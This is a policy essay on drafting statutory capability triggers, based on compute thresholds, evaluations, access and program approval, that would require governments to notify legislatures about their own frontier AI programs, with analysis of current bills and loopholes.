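# Drafting capability triggers for notifying legislatures about government frontier AI programs

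## What a capability trigger is and how to judge one

A capability trigger is a clause in a law that requires a government to tell its legislature when one of its own frontier artificial intelligence (AI) programs reaches a stated level. The level may describe what an AI system can do, such as breaking into a computer network without human help, or it may be a proxy for ability, such as the amount of computation used to build the system. These state frontier AI programs are government efforts to train, adapt or operate AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day, whether an agency or a contractor runs them. A crossing occurs when a program reaches the level named in the trigger, and it starts the duty to notify.

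Periodic reports are an older way to keep legislatures informed. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the intelligence committee sent to the full Senate in May, would require a report every 180 days on novel uses of AI. Each report shows a program as it stood when officials wrote it, and AI systems can change a great deal before the next one is due. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the computation used to train leading systems has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so a yearly report can miss a fourfold increase.

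Secrecy makes the gap worse. When a company builds a stronger system, it usually sells it, and customers, journalists and competitors soon find out what it can do, but a classified government program has no customers or press coverage. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) made a similar point about intelligence work in general when the committee passed its version of the yearly intelligence bill, saying that the committee has a heavier duty to oversee the agencies because they work out of public sight. A notice that arrives within days also reaches members while the government is still deciding what to do with the system.

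### Terms from AI development

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Developers train a model by exposing it to data and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. They begin with one long, expensive run, called pre-training, and follow it with fine-tuning, which is shorter additional training that adapts the model to a task or strengthens a skill. During training they save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at a given moment. Evaluators can test a checkpoint much as they would a finished model, without waiting for the run to end.

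Fine-tuning matters to a drafter because it can add a lot of capability with little computation. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that it usually takes around 1 percent of the computation used for pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. They also cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements made after pre-training can add as much capability as multiplying the training computation by 5 to 20. A model well below a capability trigger can therefore cross it within a month without another large training run.

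Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold used in several American proposals, a program would need about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 50,000 of these chips running for between ten and eleven weeks. Real runs take longer because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

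### The parts of a clause

Take an invented clause:

> The Program shall test each model on the network-intrusion tasks in Annex A every 30 days during training and again before first operational use. If the Inspector General finds that a model has completed at least half of the tasks without human help, the head of the agency shall notify the intelligence committees of both chambers in writing within seven days, stating the test results, the model's training compute and its planned uses.

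It has six elements.

| Element | In the invented clause |
|---|---|
| What the clause measures | Share of the Annex A tasks that a model completes without human help |
| Level | Half |
| Moment of measurement | Every 30 days during training, and before first operational use |
| Certifier (the person or body whose finding has legal effect) | The Inspector General |
| Deadline | Seven days after the finding |
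| Recipient and content of the notice | Intelligence committees of both chambers; test results, training compute, planned uses |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly divides AI accident reporting into the event, the information reported, who reports it and who receives it. Its list doesn't include a certifier or a time of measurement. An accident has a date and usually a witness, but someone has to look for a capability, so the law must specify who does this and when.

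Reading the invented clause element by element also exposes a fault. The seven days run from the Inspector General's finding, but the clause sets no time limit for making that finding. A model could pass the halfway mark the day after a test and go unmeasured for 29 days, and the Inspector General could then take three months to make the finding, without anyone breaking the law.

The content of the notice depends on when it goes out. Before a training run, there are plans to report but no test results. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what companies could disclose at that stage, including the expected start and end dates, compute and level of capability, and whether the model is likely to approach a risk threshold. A government program would hold the same information.

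### Four kinds of trigger

A training-compute trigger fires when the number of operations used or planned for training a model passes a stated threshold. A dangerous-capability evaluation trigger fires when a model shows in a test that it can do something harmful, such as carry out a network attack or help make a biological weapon. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency set a threshold of this type for cyber capability. An AI-research-automation trigger fires when AI systems do more than a stated share of the work of building AI, or speed that work up by more than a stated factor. An expert-judgment trigger fires when a named person or panel concludes that a capability has arrived or is close.

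These four overlap with a common distinction in the literature between compute, capability and risk thresholds, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Training compute is easy to measure and forecast but is a very imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Capability is a better proxy, though harder to measure, and they would use it to decide when a developer must add safety measures. A risk threshold limits risk directly, by setting the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. Other industries use such thresholds; American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal in theory but too unreliable to base decisions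 on in practice, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well.

That weakness matters less for a duty to notify than it would elsewhere, because the legislature can weigh the risk for itself once it has facts such as compute figures and test results. In this scheme, evaluations and research automation both provide capability thresholds, while experts can be asked about either capability or risk.

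Capability thresholds have become standard practice among companies. Koessler and colleagues counted three company policies that used them, while *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, covers twelve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that such thresholds are poorly suited to cases where performance alone does not reveal the risk. For example, a government could connect an unchanged model to a weapons system without crossing any capability threshold.

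Many companies define a capability threshold as a level of ability together with the safeguards adequate to it. A notice clause drafted that way would let a program avoid reporting a model that can attack networks on the ground that safeguards prevent that use. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since rescinded, avoided this problem for the private models it covered, because a model met its definition whether or not technical safeguards blocked the dangerous use. A clause on state programs should also apply regardless of safeguards, which belong in the body of the notice.

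### Three tests for a trigger

A trigger is objective if two informed people would agree whether a program has crossed it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide for companies, sets a similar standard. It asks for thresholds stated in observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would reach the same answer. Many existing texts fall short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate, and found that thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable". One definition in Executive Order 14110 depended on "high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security, and another on a compute figure of 10²⁶ operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law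 & AI, classes the first as subjective and the second as objective.

A threshold can be objective without being a number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, at 1.56. Nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative, the largest neutral share in the survey.

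Resistance to manipulation means that a program cannot easily stay under the threshold while gaining the capability. The general problem is known as Goodhart's Law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Heim and Koessler argue that compute resists evasion fairly well, since a developer who cuts it will generally end up with a weaker model. Capability gains from fine-tuning count against this argument, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. In a survey about companies, Schuett and colleagues found strong agreement (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. An agency that expects hard questions from a committee has a similar reason to prefer a lenient threshold and a less rigorous test.

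Speed means a short detection lag, the time between a crossing and the certifier learning of it. A leading trigger fires before the capability exists, and a lagging trigger fires after someone has shown it. Compute can serve as a leading trigger because planners can estimate it before the training run, but capability generally cannot because there is nothing to test until training is under way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after deploying it. One partial remedy in the UK government's guide is a buffer, a threshold set below the serious one so that action starts before a system reaches it.

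A trigger can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Suppose a program plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP from 1 January to late May. A clause with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would require notice in December, when the planners set the budget, and any two auditors who saw the plans would agree that it applied. Now suppose the program instead takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to fine-tune it to break into networks. The total is below the threshold, so the clause requires no notice. Yet if fine-tuning had the effect of a fivefold increase in training compute, the model would match one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

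A clause based on intrusion tests would catch the fine-tuned model. But it would not trigger notice of the large run until a checkpoint could pass, perhaps in April, and staff who preferred not to report could withhold tools or running time from the model and record a low score. A clause based on expert judgment might work sooner. The chief scientist could look at the February checkpoints and write that the model will have the skill by summer. Her deputy could look at the same curves and honestly write the opposite, and an outsider could not tell which of them had applied the law correctly.

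### Missed crossings and false alarms

Any trigger will sometimes produce no notice when a model reaches the capability the legislature cares about (a missed crossing), or produce a notice when the model has not reached it (a false alarm). Raising the trigger level reduces false alarms but increases missed crossings. A respondent quoted by Schuett and colleagues warned that a compute line set too low would subject too many models to reporting each year, and that one set too high would be "decorative".

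A fixed level can also become outdated as technology advances. The Institute for Law & AI paper describes American export controls of the 1990s and early 2000s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

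How many false alarms a drafter should accept depends on what follows from an alarm. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence at hand, that the worrying capability is really there. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed crossing. Sending the notice has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. Notice is therefore the better choice whenever

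*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A needless notice takes some staff time and a briefing, and slightly raises the risk of a leak. If a missed crossing is 50 times as bad, the program should notify whenever the probability of a crossing is above 2 percent. A false alarm under a ban or a licensing rule does more harm, because it halts useful work. If halting a harmless project is half as bad as letting a dangerous one proceed, a halt is justified only when the probability of danger is above one in three. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a crude measure can be good enough for a notice and too crude for a prohibition. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend compute as a basis for notification but reject it as the sole basis for deciding what safety measures a developer must take. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*,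 also argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

This argument has a limit, because *F*, the harm from a false alarm, grows as notices accumulate. Few members and staff have the clearance to read these notices, and each needless one makes them more likely to skim the next. Developers fine-tune the same model many times, so a clause that treated every version as a new crossing could overwhelm a committee with notices from a single program. Legislatures do cut back the reports they receive. Section 616 of the U.S. Senate bill, for example, is headed "Repeal of certain report and briefing requirements". If inattention raised *F* from a fiftieth of the harm from a missed crossing to a fifth, the break-even probability would rise from 2 percent to about 17 percent.

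## Deciding which programs and which moments the duty covers

The invented clause above required tests of "each model" in "the Program" and defined neither term. A drafter has to define such terms before choosing a trigger, because a threshold has no effect on work that the clause does not cover. The drafter must choose the unit, meaning the kind of thing that can cross the threshold, and decide when the duty begins.

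### Choosing the unit

The notification duty could apply to a model, a program, a computing facility or a use. A program is an organised effort with a budget and a responsible official, and it may produce or run many models. A computing facility is a site that houses large numbers of AI chips. A use is a model applied to a particular task, such as sorting intercepted messages.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the military and intelligence agencies, directs them to adapt commercial or open-source systems but lets them develop their own where security or mission limits rule out a commercial product. If an agency trains its own model, a notification clause that covers programs would apply when officials approve the work, months before there is a model to test. A clause that covers facilities could also apply early, and it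 is becoming more practical as the government buys its own computers. The memorandum requires a plan for high-security AI computing facilities, and the administration's defense request for fiscal 2027 included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. But a facility's size shows only what it could do, since the same chips might train one very large model or run an office assistant for thousands of clerks.

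If a contractor trains the model, a clause about "the agency's models" or government-owned facilities may not cover it, since the contractor can use its own data centre. The clause should cover work done by an agency or on its behalf, and it should put the duty to notify on the agency, because committees cannot count on getting the facts from the company. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that the President has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their government work, and to work with the White House on them. The agency will therefore need contract terms that require the company to hand over compute figures and test results. The drafter must also separate a commissioned model from one that a company builds for the general market and also sells to the government. A workable test is whether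 the agency paid for the training or set its specifications.

Most government work will probably resemble the third case, in which an agency fine-tunes a commercial model on classified data. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* assesses the June memorandum. In it, Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), writes that the national security agencies depend on privately built computers and models that the government cannot replicate. If he is right, a duty limited to models that the government trains from scratch would apply to very little. A model-based clause covers fine-tuning only if it counts a modified version as a new model. A facility-based clause will often miss fine-tuning, because it needs comparatively few chips.

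In the last case, an agency runs an unmodified commercial model at very large scale. The public may already know what the model can do, but the legislature would want to know about the scale. If one copy needs eight chips, a site with 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies at once, and these could search for weaknesses in foreign networks day and night. Testing a single copy would not reveal this. A clause based on facilities or uses would cover this case, as would one based on programs if its definition of a program includes operating a model as well as building one.

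| Case | Model | Program | Computing facility | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency trains its own model | Yes, once there is a checkpoint to test | Yes, from approval | Yes, if the site is large enough | Only when someone proposes a task for it |
| Contractor trains one for the agency | Only if the clause covers commissioned models | Yes, if the definition includes contractors | Only if the clause covers private sites | Only when someone proposes a task for it |
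| Agency fine-tunes a commercial model | Yes, if a modified version counts as new | Yes | Often not | Yes, if the task is new |
| Agency runs an unmodified model at large scale | No | Yes, if the definition includes operation | Yes, if the site is large enough | Yes, if the task is new |

The program is the best unit to carry the duty, since it can cover all four cases. Models are still the things that evaluators test. Attaching the duty to the program also limits the flood of notices that repeated fine-tuning could cause, because the clause can require one notice for each program at each capability level, however many versions pass the test. Its weakness is that an agency decides where one program ends and another begins. Officials could split a large effort into three small ones, each below the threshold. A definition can deal with this by joining together work that shares the same resources:

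> "Covered program" means an effort by an agency, or by any person acting for it, to train, modify or operate an AI model at or above the level in Annex B. The agency shall treat as one program all efforts that use the same model, or versions of it, for related purposes.

People could disagree about what counts as "related purposes," but without those words, every office that used the same commercial model would belong to a single program, and one notice could cover much of the government.

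### Choosing the moment

The earliest moment the duty can cover is when an official approves the plan or the budget. The official's signature leaves a record, and notice at this stage reaches the legislature while it can still refuse to fund the program.

Budgets can be an unreliable trigger for notification. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, the bill includes a finding that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the budget documents sent to the committees. The bill also notes that only one intelligence agency has achieved a clean financial audit, though the law has required audited statements since 2014. The $46 billion for AI infrastructure was part of a request for reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by simple majority. MeriTalk reports that House appropriators objected to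 its separate timetable and committees. A clause tied to the annual budget request could miss a program funded this way. It would be safer to start the duty when a named official approves the plan, whatever the source of the money.

The start of training is almost as easy to date, since computer logs record it. It works well as a trigger for a large run by an agency or contractor, but poorly for fine-tuning, which may begin several times a month. It can't be used for an unmodified commercial model, because there is no government training run.

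First internal use comes when staff let the model do real work, perhaps on the agency's own code. Some of the danger exists by then, because a spy could steal the parameters or the model could damage the systems it can reach. But an agency may call early use a test. A drafter can avoid that dispute by naming an event that leaves evidence, such as the first time anyone connects the model to operational data or to a network outside the laboratory.

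Deployment is the last of the four moments and the easiest to postpone on paper. An agency could run a "pilot" with several hundred users for a year before declaring the system deployed. By then, officials would have made most of the decisions a committee might want to question.

Notice at two of these moments would cover the four cases reasonably well:

> The agency head shall notify the committees within seven days after any official approves the plan for a covered program, and at least 14 days before anyone first connects the program's model to operational data or an outside network, even if the agency calls the connection a test.

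The first notice informs the committees that a program exists, and the second that it is about to be put to practical use. Neither depends on a finding about capability. The capability trigger applies between the two notices, while evaluators test the checkpoints.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress has previously regulated the government's own weapons research at an early stage. The Spratt-Furse provision, named after Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse, was part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 1994, which became law in November 1993. It barred the secretary of energy from research and development that could lead to the production of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of that of the Hiroshima bomb. Supporters worried that a president would be more willing to use small weapons.

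This was a ban, which is much stronger than a duty to notify, but it also had to define which programs it covered and when it applied. It covered weapons defined by a number, and it applied at the research stage, long before anyone could build the device. The words "could lead to" caused more trouble than the number. The George W. Bush administration argued that the ban had a chilling effect, because scientists could not tell in advance which studies might lead to a low-yield weapon. Congress repealed the ban in 2003 and moved the restriction to a later stage. The Energy Department could now do the research, but it could not begin engineering development of a low-yield weapon unless Congress specifically authorized it.

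A separate duty, which dates from 2002 and is now in section 4209 of the Atomic Energy Defense Act, requires the secretary to request funds specifically for developing a new or modified nuclear weapon. The department therefore cannot pay for the work out of a general research account. This duty comes closest to a notice clause, because Congress learns from the request what the department plans to build.

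Two features of nuclear work made these rules easier to write. The nuclear program divides warhead development into numbered phases, from concept study through development engineering to production, and a statute can refer to one of them. AI development has no agreed phases, so an AI clause has to describe its own. Weapon designers also choose a yield before they start, but AI developers cannot reliably choose a system's capabilities in advance. A duty that starts at approval should therefore depend on facts in the plan, such as the system's purpose and the data it will use.

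### Section 705 of the Senate intelligence bill

Section 705 of the U.S. Senate's intelligence bill, S. 4615, is the nearest thing to such a duty in recent American legislation. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence committees a combined report on every "novel use" of AI that any intelligence agency is considering for the following year. The first report would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and another would be due every 180 days after that. Each would be classified. The section would expire on 1 October 2032, so the committees would receive 12 reports if the bill became law on 1 January 2027.

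An AI use counts as novel in any of three situations:

- the capability has not previously appeared in the agency's inventory of AI uses;
- the use would break a restriction written in that inventory; or
- the use is "high-impact" as the policies of the executive branch define that term.

The required contents are good. Each report would describe the hardware and software needed, the proposed application, its risks and advantages, and the planned safeguards. It would also cover the testing already done, the testing still needed and whether the agencies can pay for it, and any expected rise in costs. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the section's purpose as informing the committees before deployment. Because the section applies to uses of AI, it could cover an unmodified commercial model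 that an agency puts to a new task.

The definition is much weaker, because agencies control the terms that determine what they must report. If an inventory entry reads "language models for analysing foreign communications", an agency could replace a modest model with a far more capable one and say that the entry already covers it. The second situation also depends on the inventory, and an agency could avoid reporting a breach by amending the restriction first.

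For the third, the executive branch writes the definition and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, came with a framework that listed high-impact uses of AI for national security agencies. In June 2026, a White House memorandum rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which may well include the framework. It also ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, one that should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The committee had sent its bill to the Senate two weeks before the memorandum, so the meaning of "high-impact" may have changed while the bill was waiting for a vote.

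The timing leaves a gap as well. Suppose the Director sends a report on 1 March, and an agency thinks of a new use on 10 March and begins it in June. The next report is due on 28 August, nearly three months after the use began. Even then the agency might leave it out, because the section covers uses that an agency "is considering employing" in the coming year, and this one is already under way. A sentence requiring notice of any novel use that began since the last report would close the gap.

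The section's most serious limit as a capability trigger is that it covers uses of AI but not development. An agency would have nothing to report if it trained a model that breaks into networks without human help, kept it in a laboratory and proposed no use for it within the year. The section also applies only to the intelligence agencies. The June memorandum directs the secretary of energy to develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for applying AI to science, and much of that work could fall outside the section. Section 703 of the bill is closer to a capability measure because it would have AI officers check that each agency's tests keep pace with the systems under evaluation, but the bill names no recipient in Congress for this new review.

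The bill appears not to have become law by late November 2026. Congress has passed earlier intelligence bills as part of the annual defense authorization act, including the one for fiscal 2025, but this year's defense act was also unfinished. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the defense act, with control of both chambers about to change. Huber's local newspaper column, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026), said on 28 November that negotiations were continuing.

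The House has its own version, H.R. 9624, which the House Intelligence Committee passed in July. The committee's summary lists a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, a larger role for the NSA's AI Security Center, more money for frontier models and stronger requirements to share information on AI threats and safety. It does not mention a report on novel uses, though a summary can leave out sections of a bill. Whether section 705 stays in the final bill will probably depend on negotiation between the two chambers.

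### A trigger based on access to data

S. 4402 (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Adam Schiff introduced in April, would instead require notice before any new AI system gets access to "unminimized" information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). This is raw surveillance data to which officials have not yet applied the rules that limit what they may keep and share about Americans. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence would have to provide the system's name, function and access, and an assessment of whether the use is lawful.

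The notice would go to the intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers and to the presiding judges of the two FISA courts. Within 120 days, the same recipients would also get a one-time report on existing systems, with an unclassified version for the public. That report would have to identify the government office or private company that "developed, trained, initiated the training of, or intentionally modified" each system. The quoted phrase would also work well in a definition of a covered program, because it covers agencies, contractors and anyone who fine-tunes a system.

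Access has several strengths as a trigger. Someone must grant the system permission to read the data, and that normally leaves a record, so two auditors should agree on whether it happened. What counts as access does not depend on an inventory or executive policy. The duty also applies before a single event, so the legislature does not have to wait for the next periodic report.

But the trigger has no connection with capability. The bill would require notice for a simple program that sorts recordings by language, if it met the broad definition of AI, but not for a model able to attack a power grid, if that model never touched FISA data. It is also unclear whether an updated version of an approved model counts as a "future" system. An agency could comply by sending the notice an hour before it grants access, which a minimum period, such as the 14 days suggested above, would prevent. The bill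 looks unlikely to pass, since PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, showed no cosponsors in mid-June. Drafters could still use its method for the unmodified commercial model, by requiring notice before a system gains access to raw surveillance data, weapons controls or foreign networks.

### What the executive branch already has to report

The June memorandum requires several reports, but its published text names no recipient in Congress for any of them, and none depends on a model reaching a stated capability. A separate duty to notify Congress would therefore not duplicate them. Agency heads who grant a contractor an exemption from the memorandum's termination rules must tell two White House advisers in writing within 30 days. The secretary of war, acting through the head of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to send the President's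 science adviser and the National Cyber Director standard methods for testing national security AI. The new governance policy must contain its own reporting requirements. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which might add other duties.

The government may therefore soon have some of what a notice clause needs. Nguyen observes that the Biden administration ran voluntary testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body, and that the new policy brings testing into the national security agencies. If the agencies carry this out, they will hold test results that a statute could order them to pass on. Nguyen recommends that Congress write the memorandum's main elements into the defense and intelligence bills. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that accountability within the chain of command will work unless the people enforcing it respect outside checks. NSM-25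 lasted less than 20 months before the next administration replaced it, which supports putting the duty in a statute.

The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee must report to Congress. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 created this group of senior officials to study where advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most intellectual work. The committee must consider how the department should adopt and control such systems and what rival countries are doing. Its report to the defense committees is due by 31 January 2027, and the group expires at the end of that year. The report could help a legislature choose sensible thresholds. But its deadline is fixed, so a Pentagon program that reached a dangerous capability in February 2027 would not trigger any further notice under this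 section.

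## Training compute as the trigger

Unlike a reporting date fixed in a statute, training compute is connected to what a program is building. But a clause that uses compute as a trigger must also define how to count it.

### Two ways to count

One method starts from the design of the model. Developers break training data into tokens, which are fragments of text that average a little less than a word. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: roughly two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives a standard approximation:

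training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10¹¹) on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10¹³) takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. Suppose the program then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, which is later training in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters shift towards whatever scored well. The new total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ crosses the threshold only if the clause counts this later training. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

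The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × rated speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of their rated speed that chips sustain in real work. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 chips each rated at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about eight times the speed of an A100, together perform 10²⁰ operations per second. They reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

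The two results will rarely match exactly. A hardware count includes work lost to crashes and restarts, and it depends on what staff assume about utilization. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, notes that the industry has no standard for measuring or reporting compute. An agency could use that gap to underreport. If its staff assume 30 percent utilization for a run that achieved 40 percent, a true total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations becomes 9 × 10²⁵ on paper. A clause can remove most of the temptation by requiring both calculations and applying the higher one. It should also cover "integer or floating-point operations", since Heim and Koessler point out that developers may not always rely on floating-point arithmetic.

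### Tying the notice to the plan

A duty to notify that starts only when a run crosses the compute threshold can come too late. With a seven-day deadline, the committees would hear about the 12-day run on day 19, when the training might already be over.

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates companies, partly deals with this. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will pass. The Act's preamble gives the reason: developers allocate computing resources well in advance, so they know the total before training ends. Learning that a model will pass is the right event, but two weeks is too long for a fast run. An agency could approve a plan on Monday, start on Tuesday and finish before the notice fell due. A clause needs a minimum period before training begins:

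> The agency head shall notify the committees at least 30 days before training begins under any plan that would bring a model's cumulative training compute above the threshold. If a model passes the threshold without such notice, the agency head shall notify the committees within three days.

The word "cumulative" makes the clause cover the reinforcement learning in the example above, because the compute planned for that stage would take the total over the threshold. The second sentence covers a program that plans for 9.5 × 10²⁵ and overshoots. Drafters who expect planners to aim just below the threshold can set the planning figure at half the threshold.

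### What an outsider could check

Besides being objective and known early, training compute can be verified by outsiders without access to the model's design or training data, as both Heim and Koessler and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* point out. This may be its most useful property for a secret program, because an auditor could check the total without clearance for the intelligence used to train the model.

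Both works focus on companies, and cloud providers, which already bill customers by the chip-hour, would do much of the outside checking they describe. Those bills would also exist if a contractor rented space in a commercial data centre. A government-owned facility has no such supplier, so the auditor would need other records.

Purchase records show how many chips the facility has, which limits how much computing it can do. With 20,000 of the chips in the example, it would need at least 23 days to reach 10²⁶ even if every chip ran at its full rated speed. Electricity meters show when the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a model or running one. Job logs, kept by the software that assigns work to chips, record which task used how many chips and for how long. They come closest to a direct count, but they are the easiest for staff to edit or label misleadingly. An auditor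 should therefore compare all three. If the logs account for only 60 percent of the chip-hours that the meters imply, staff should have to explain the rest.

Spending is a weaker check, because a committee reading budget lines would probably not notice a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for such a run would cost about $70 million, under optimistic price assumptions, and they cite research in which the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Even at the 2024 price, the run would cost less than 0.2% of the $46 billion that the administration requested for AI infrastructure.

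Even a verified count of training operations is a poor guide to what a model can do. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations in which more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these correlations is loose. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero at arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² training operations.

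A compute trigger can also miss small specialist models. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for poisonous molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Executive Order 14110 tried to cover specialist biology models by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this works, because biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models and there is little evidence on how their abilities grow with compute. An auditor would also have to inspect the training data to tell which threshold applied, so checking from outside would no longer be enough.

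### The FRONTIER Act and the EU threshold

One of the most recent American definitions of a "frontier model" is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July to regulate private developers. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The 9 × 10²⁵ model in the example would therefore cross the threshold during its reinforcement learning.

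A drafter could borrow this count but replace "substantial modification" with "any further training", which would be clearer. Elsewhere the bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature, and that definition makes little sense in a sentence about training compute.

The rest of the definition does not work for government programs. It covers only models that someone makes available or uses in interstate or foreign commerce, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The bill requires notice to Congress within three days, but only after the secretary of commerce issues or renews an emergency order against a developer.

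The European threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The count is broader than the American one, because the Act's preamble includes compute used to generate artificial training data as well as pre-training and fine-tuning. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

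The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines use a lower figure of 10²³ operations to decide which models count as general-purpose, with exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations does not count if it can only transcribe speech. A notice clause is better without such exceptions, because an unneeded notice about a transcription model takes very little of a committee's time, while an exception would let an agency argue about whether it applies.

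The Act does not cover state security programs either. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the market, and an agency training a model for its own use would not normally do that. A legislature could borrow the method for counting training compute from either text, but would not learn about its own government's programs from them.

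### Ways to gain capability below the threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that raise a model's capability by more than its training compute would suggest. The paper is about companies avoiding regulation, but agencies can use the same techniques, and their models could unintentionally fall below a threshold through ordinary engineering.

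Fine-tuning is the most common technique that could let a developer avoid a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found that Executive Order 14110 did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold, so a developer could stop a large run just below the threshold and call the rest of it fine-tuning. They propose counting fine-tuning only when it adds up to more than 15 percent of the original training compute. The figure comes from published scaling data, in which prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They put random variation in the error at about 1 percent, so they treat a 2 percent fall as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. A fall of that size requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute, and they round this 14.4 percent increase up to 15 percent.

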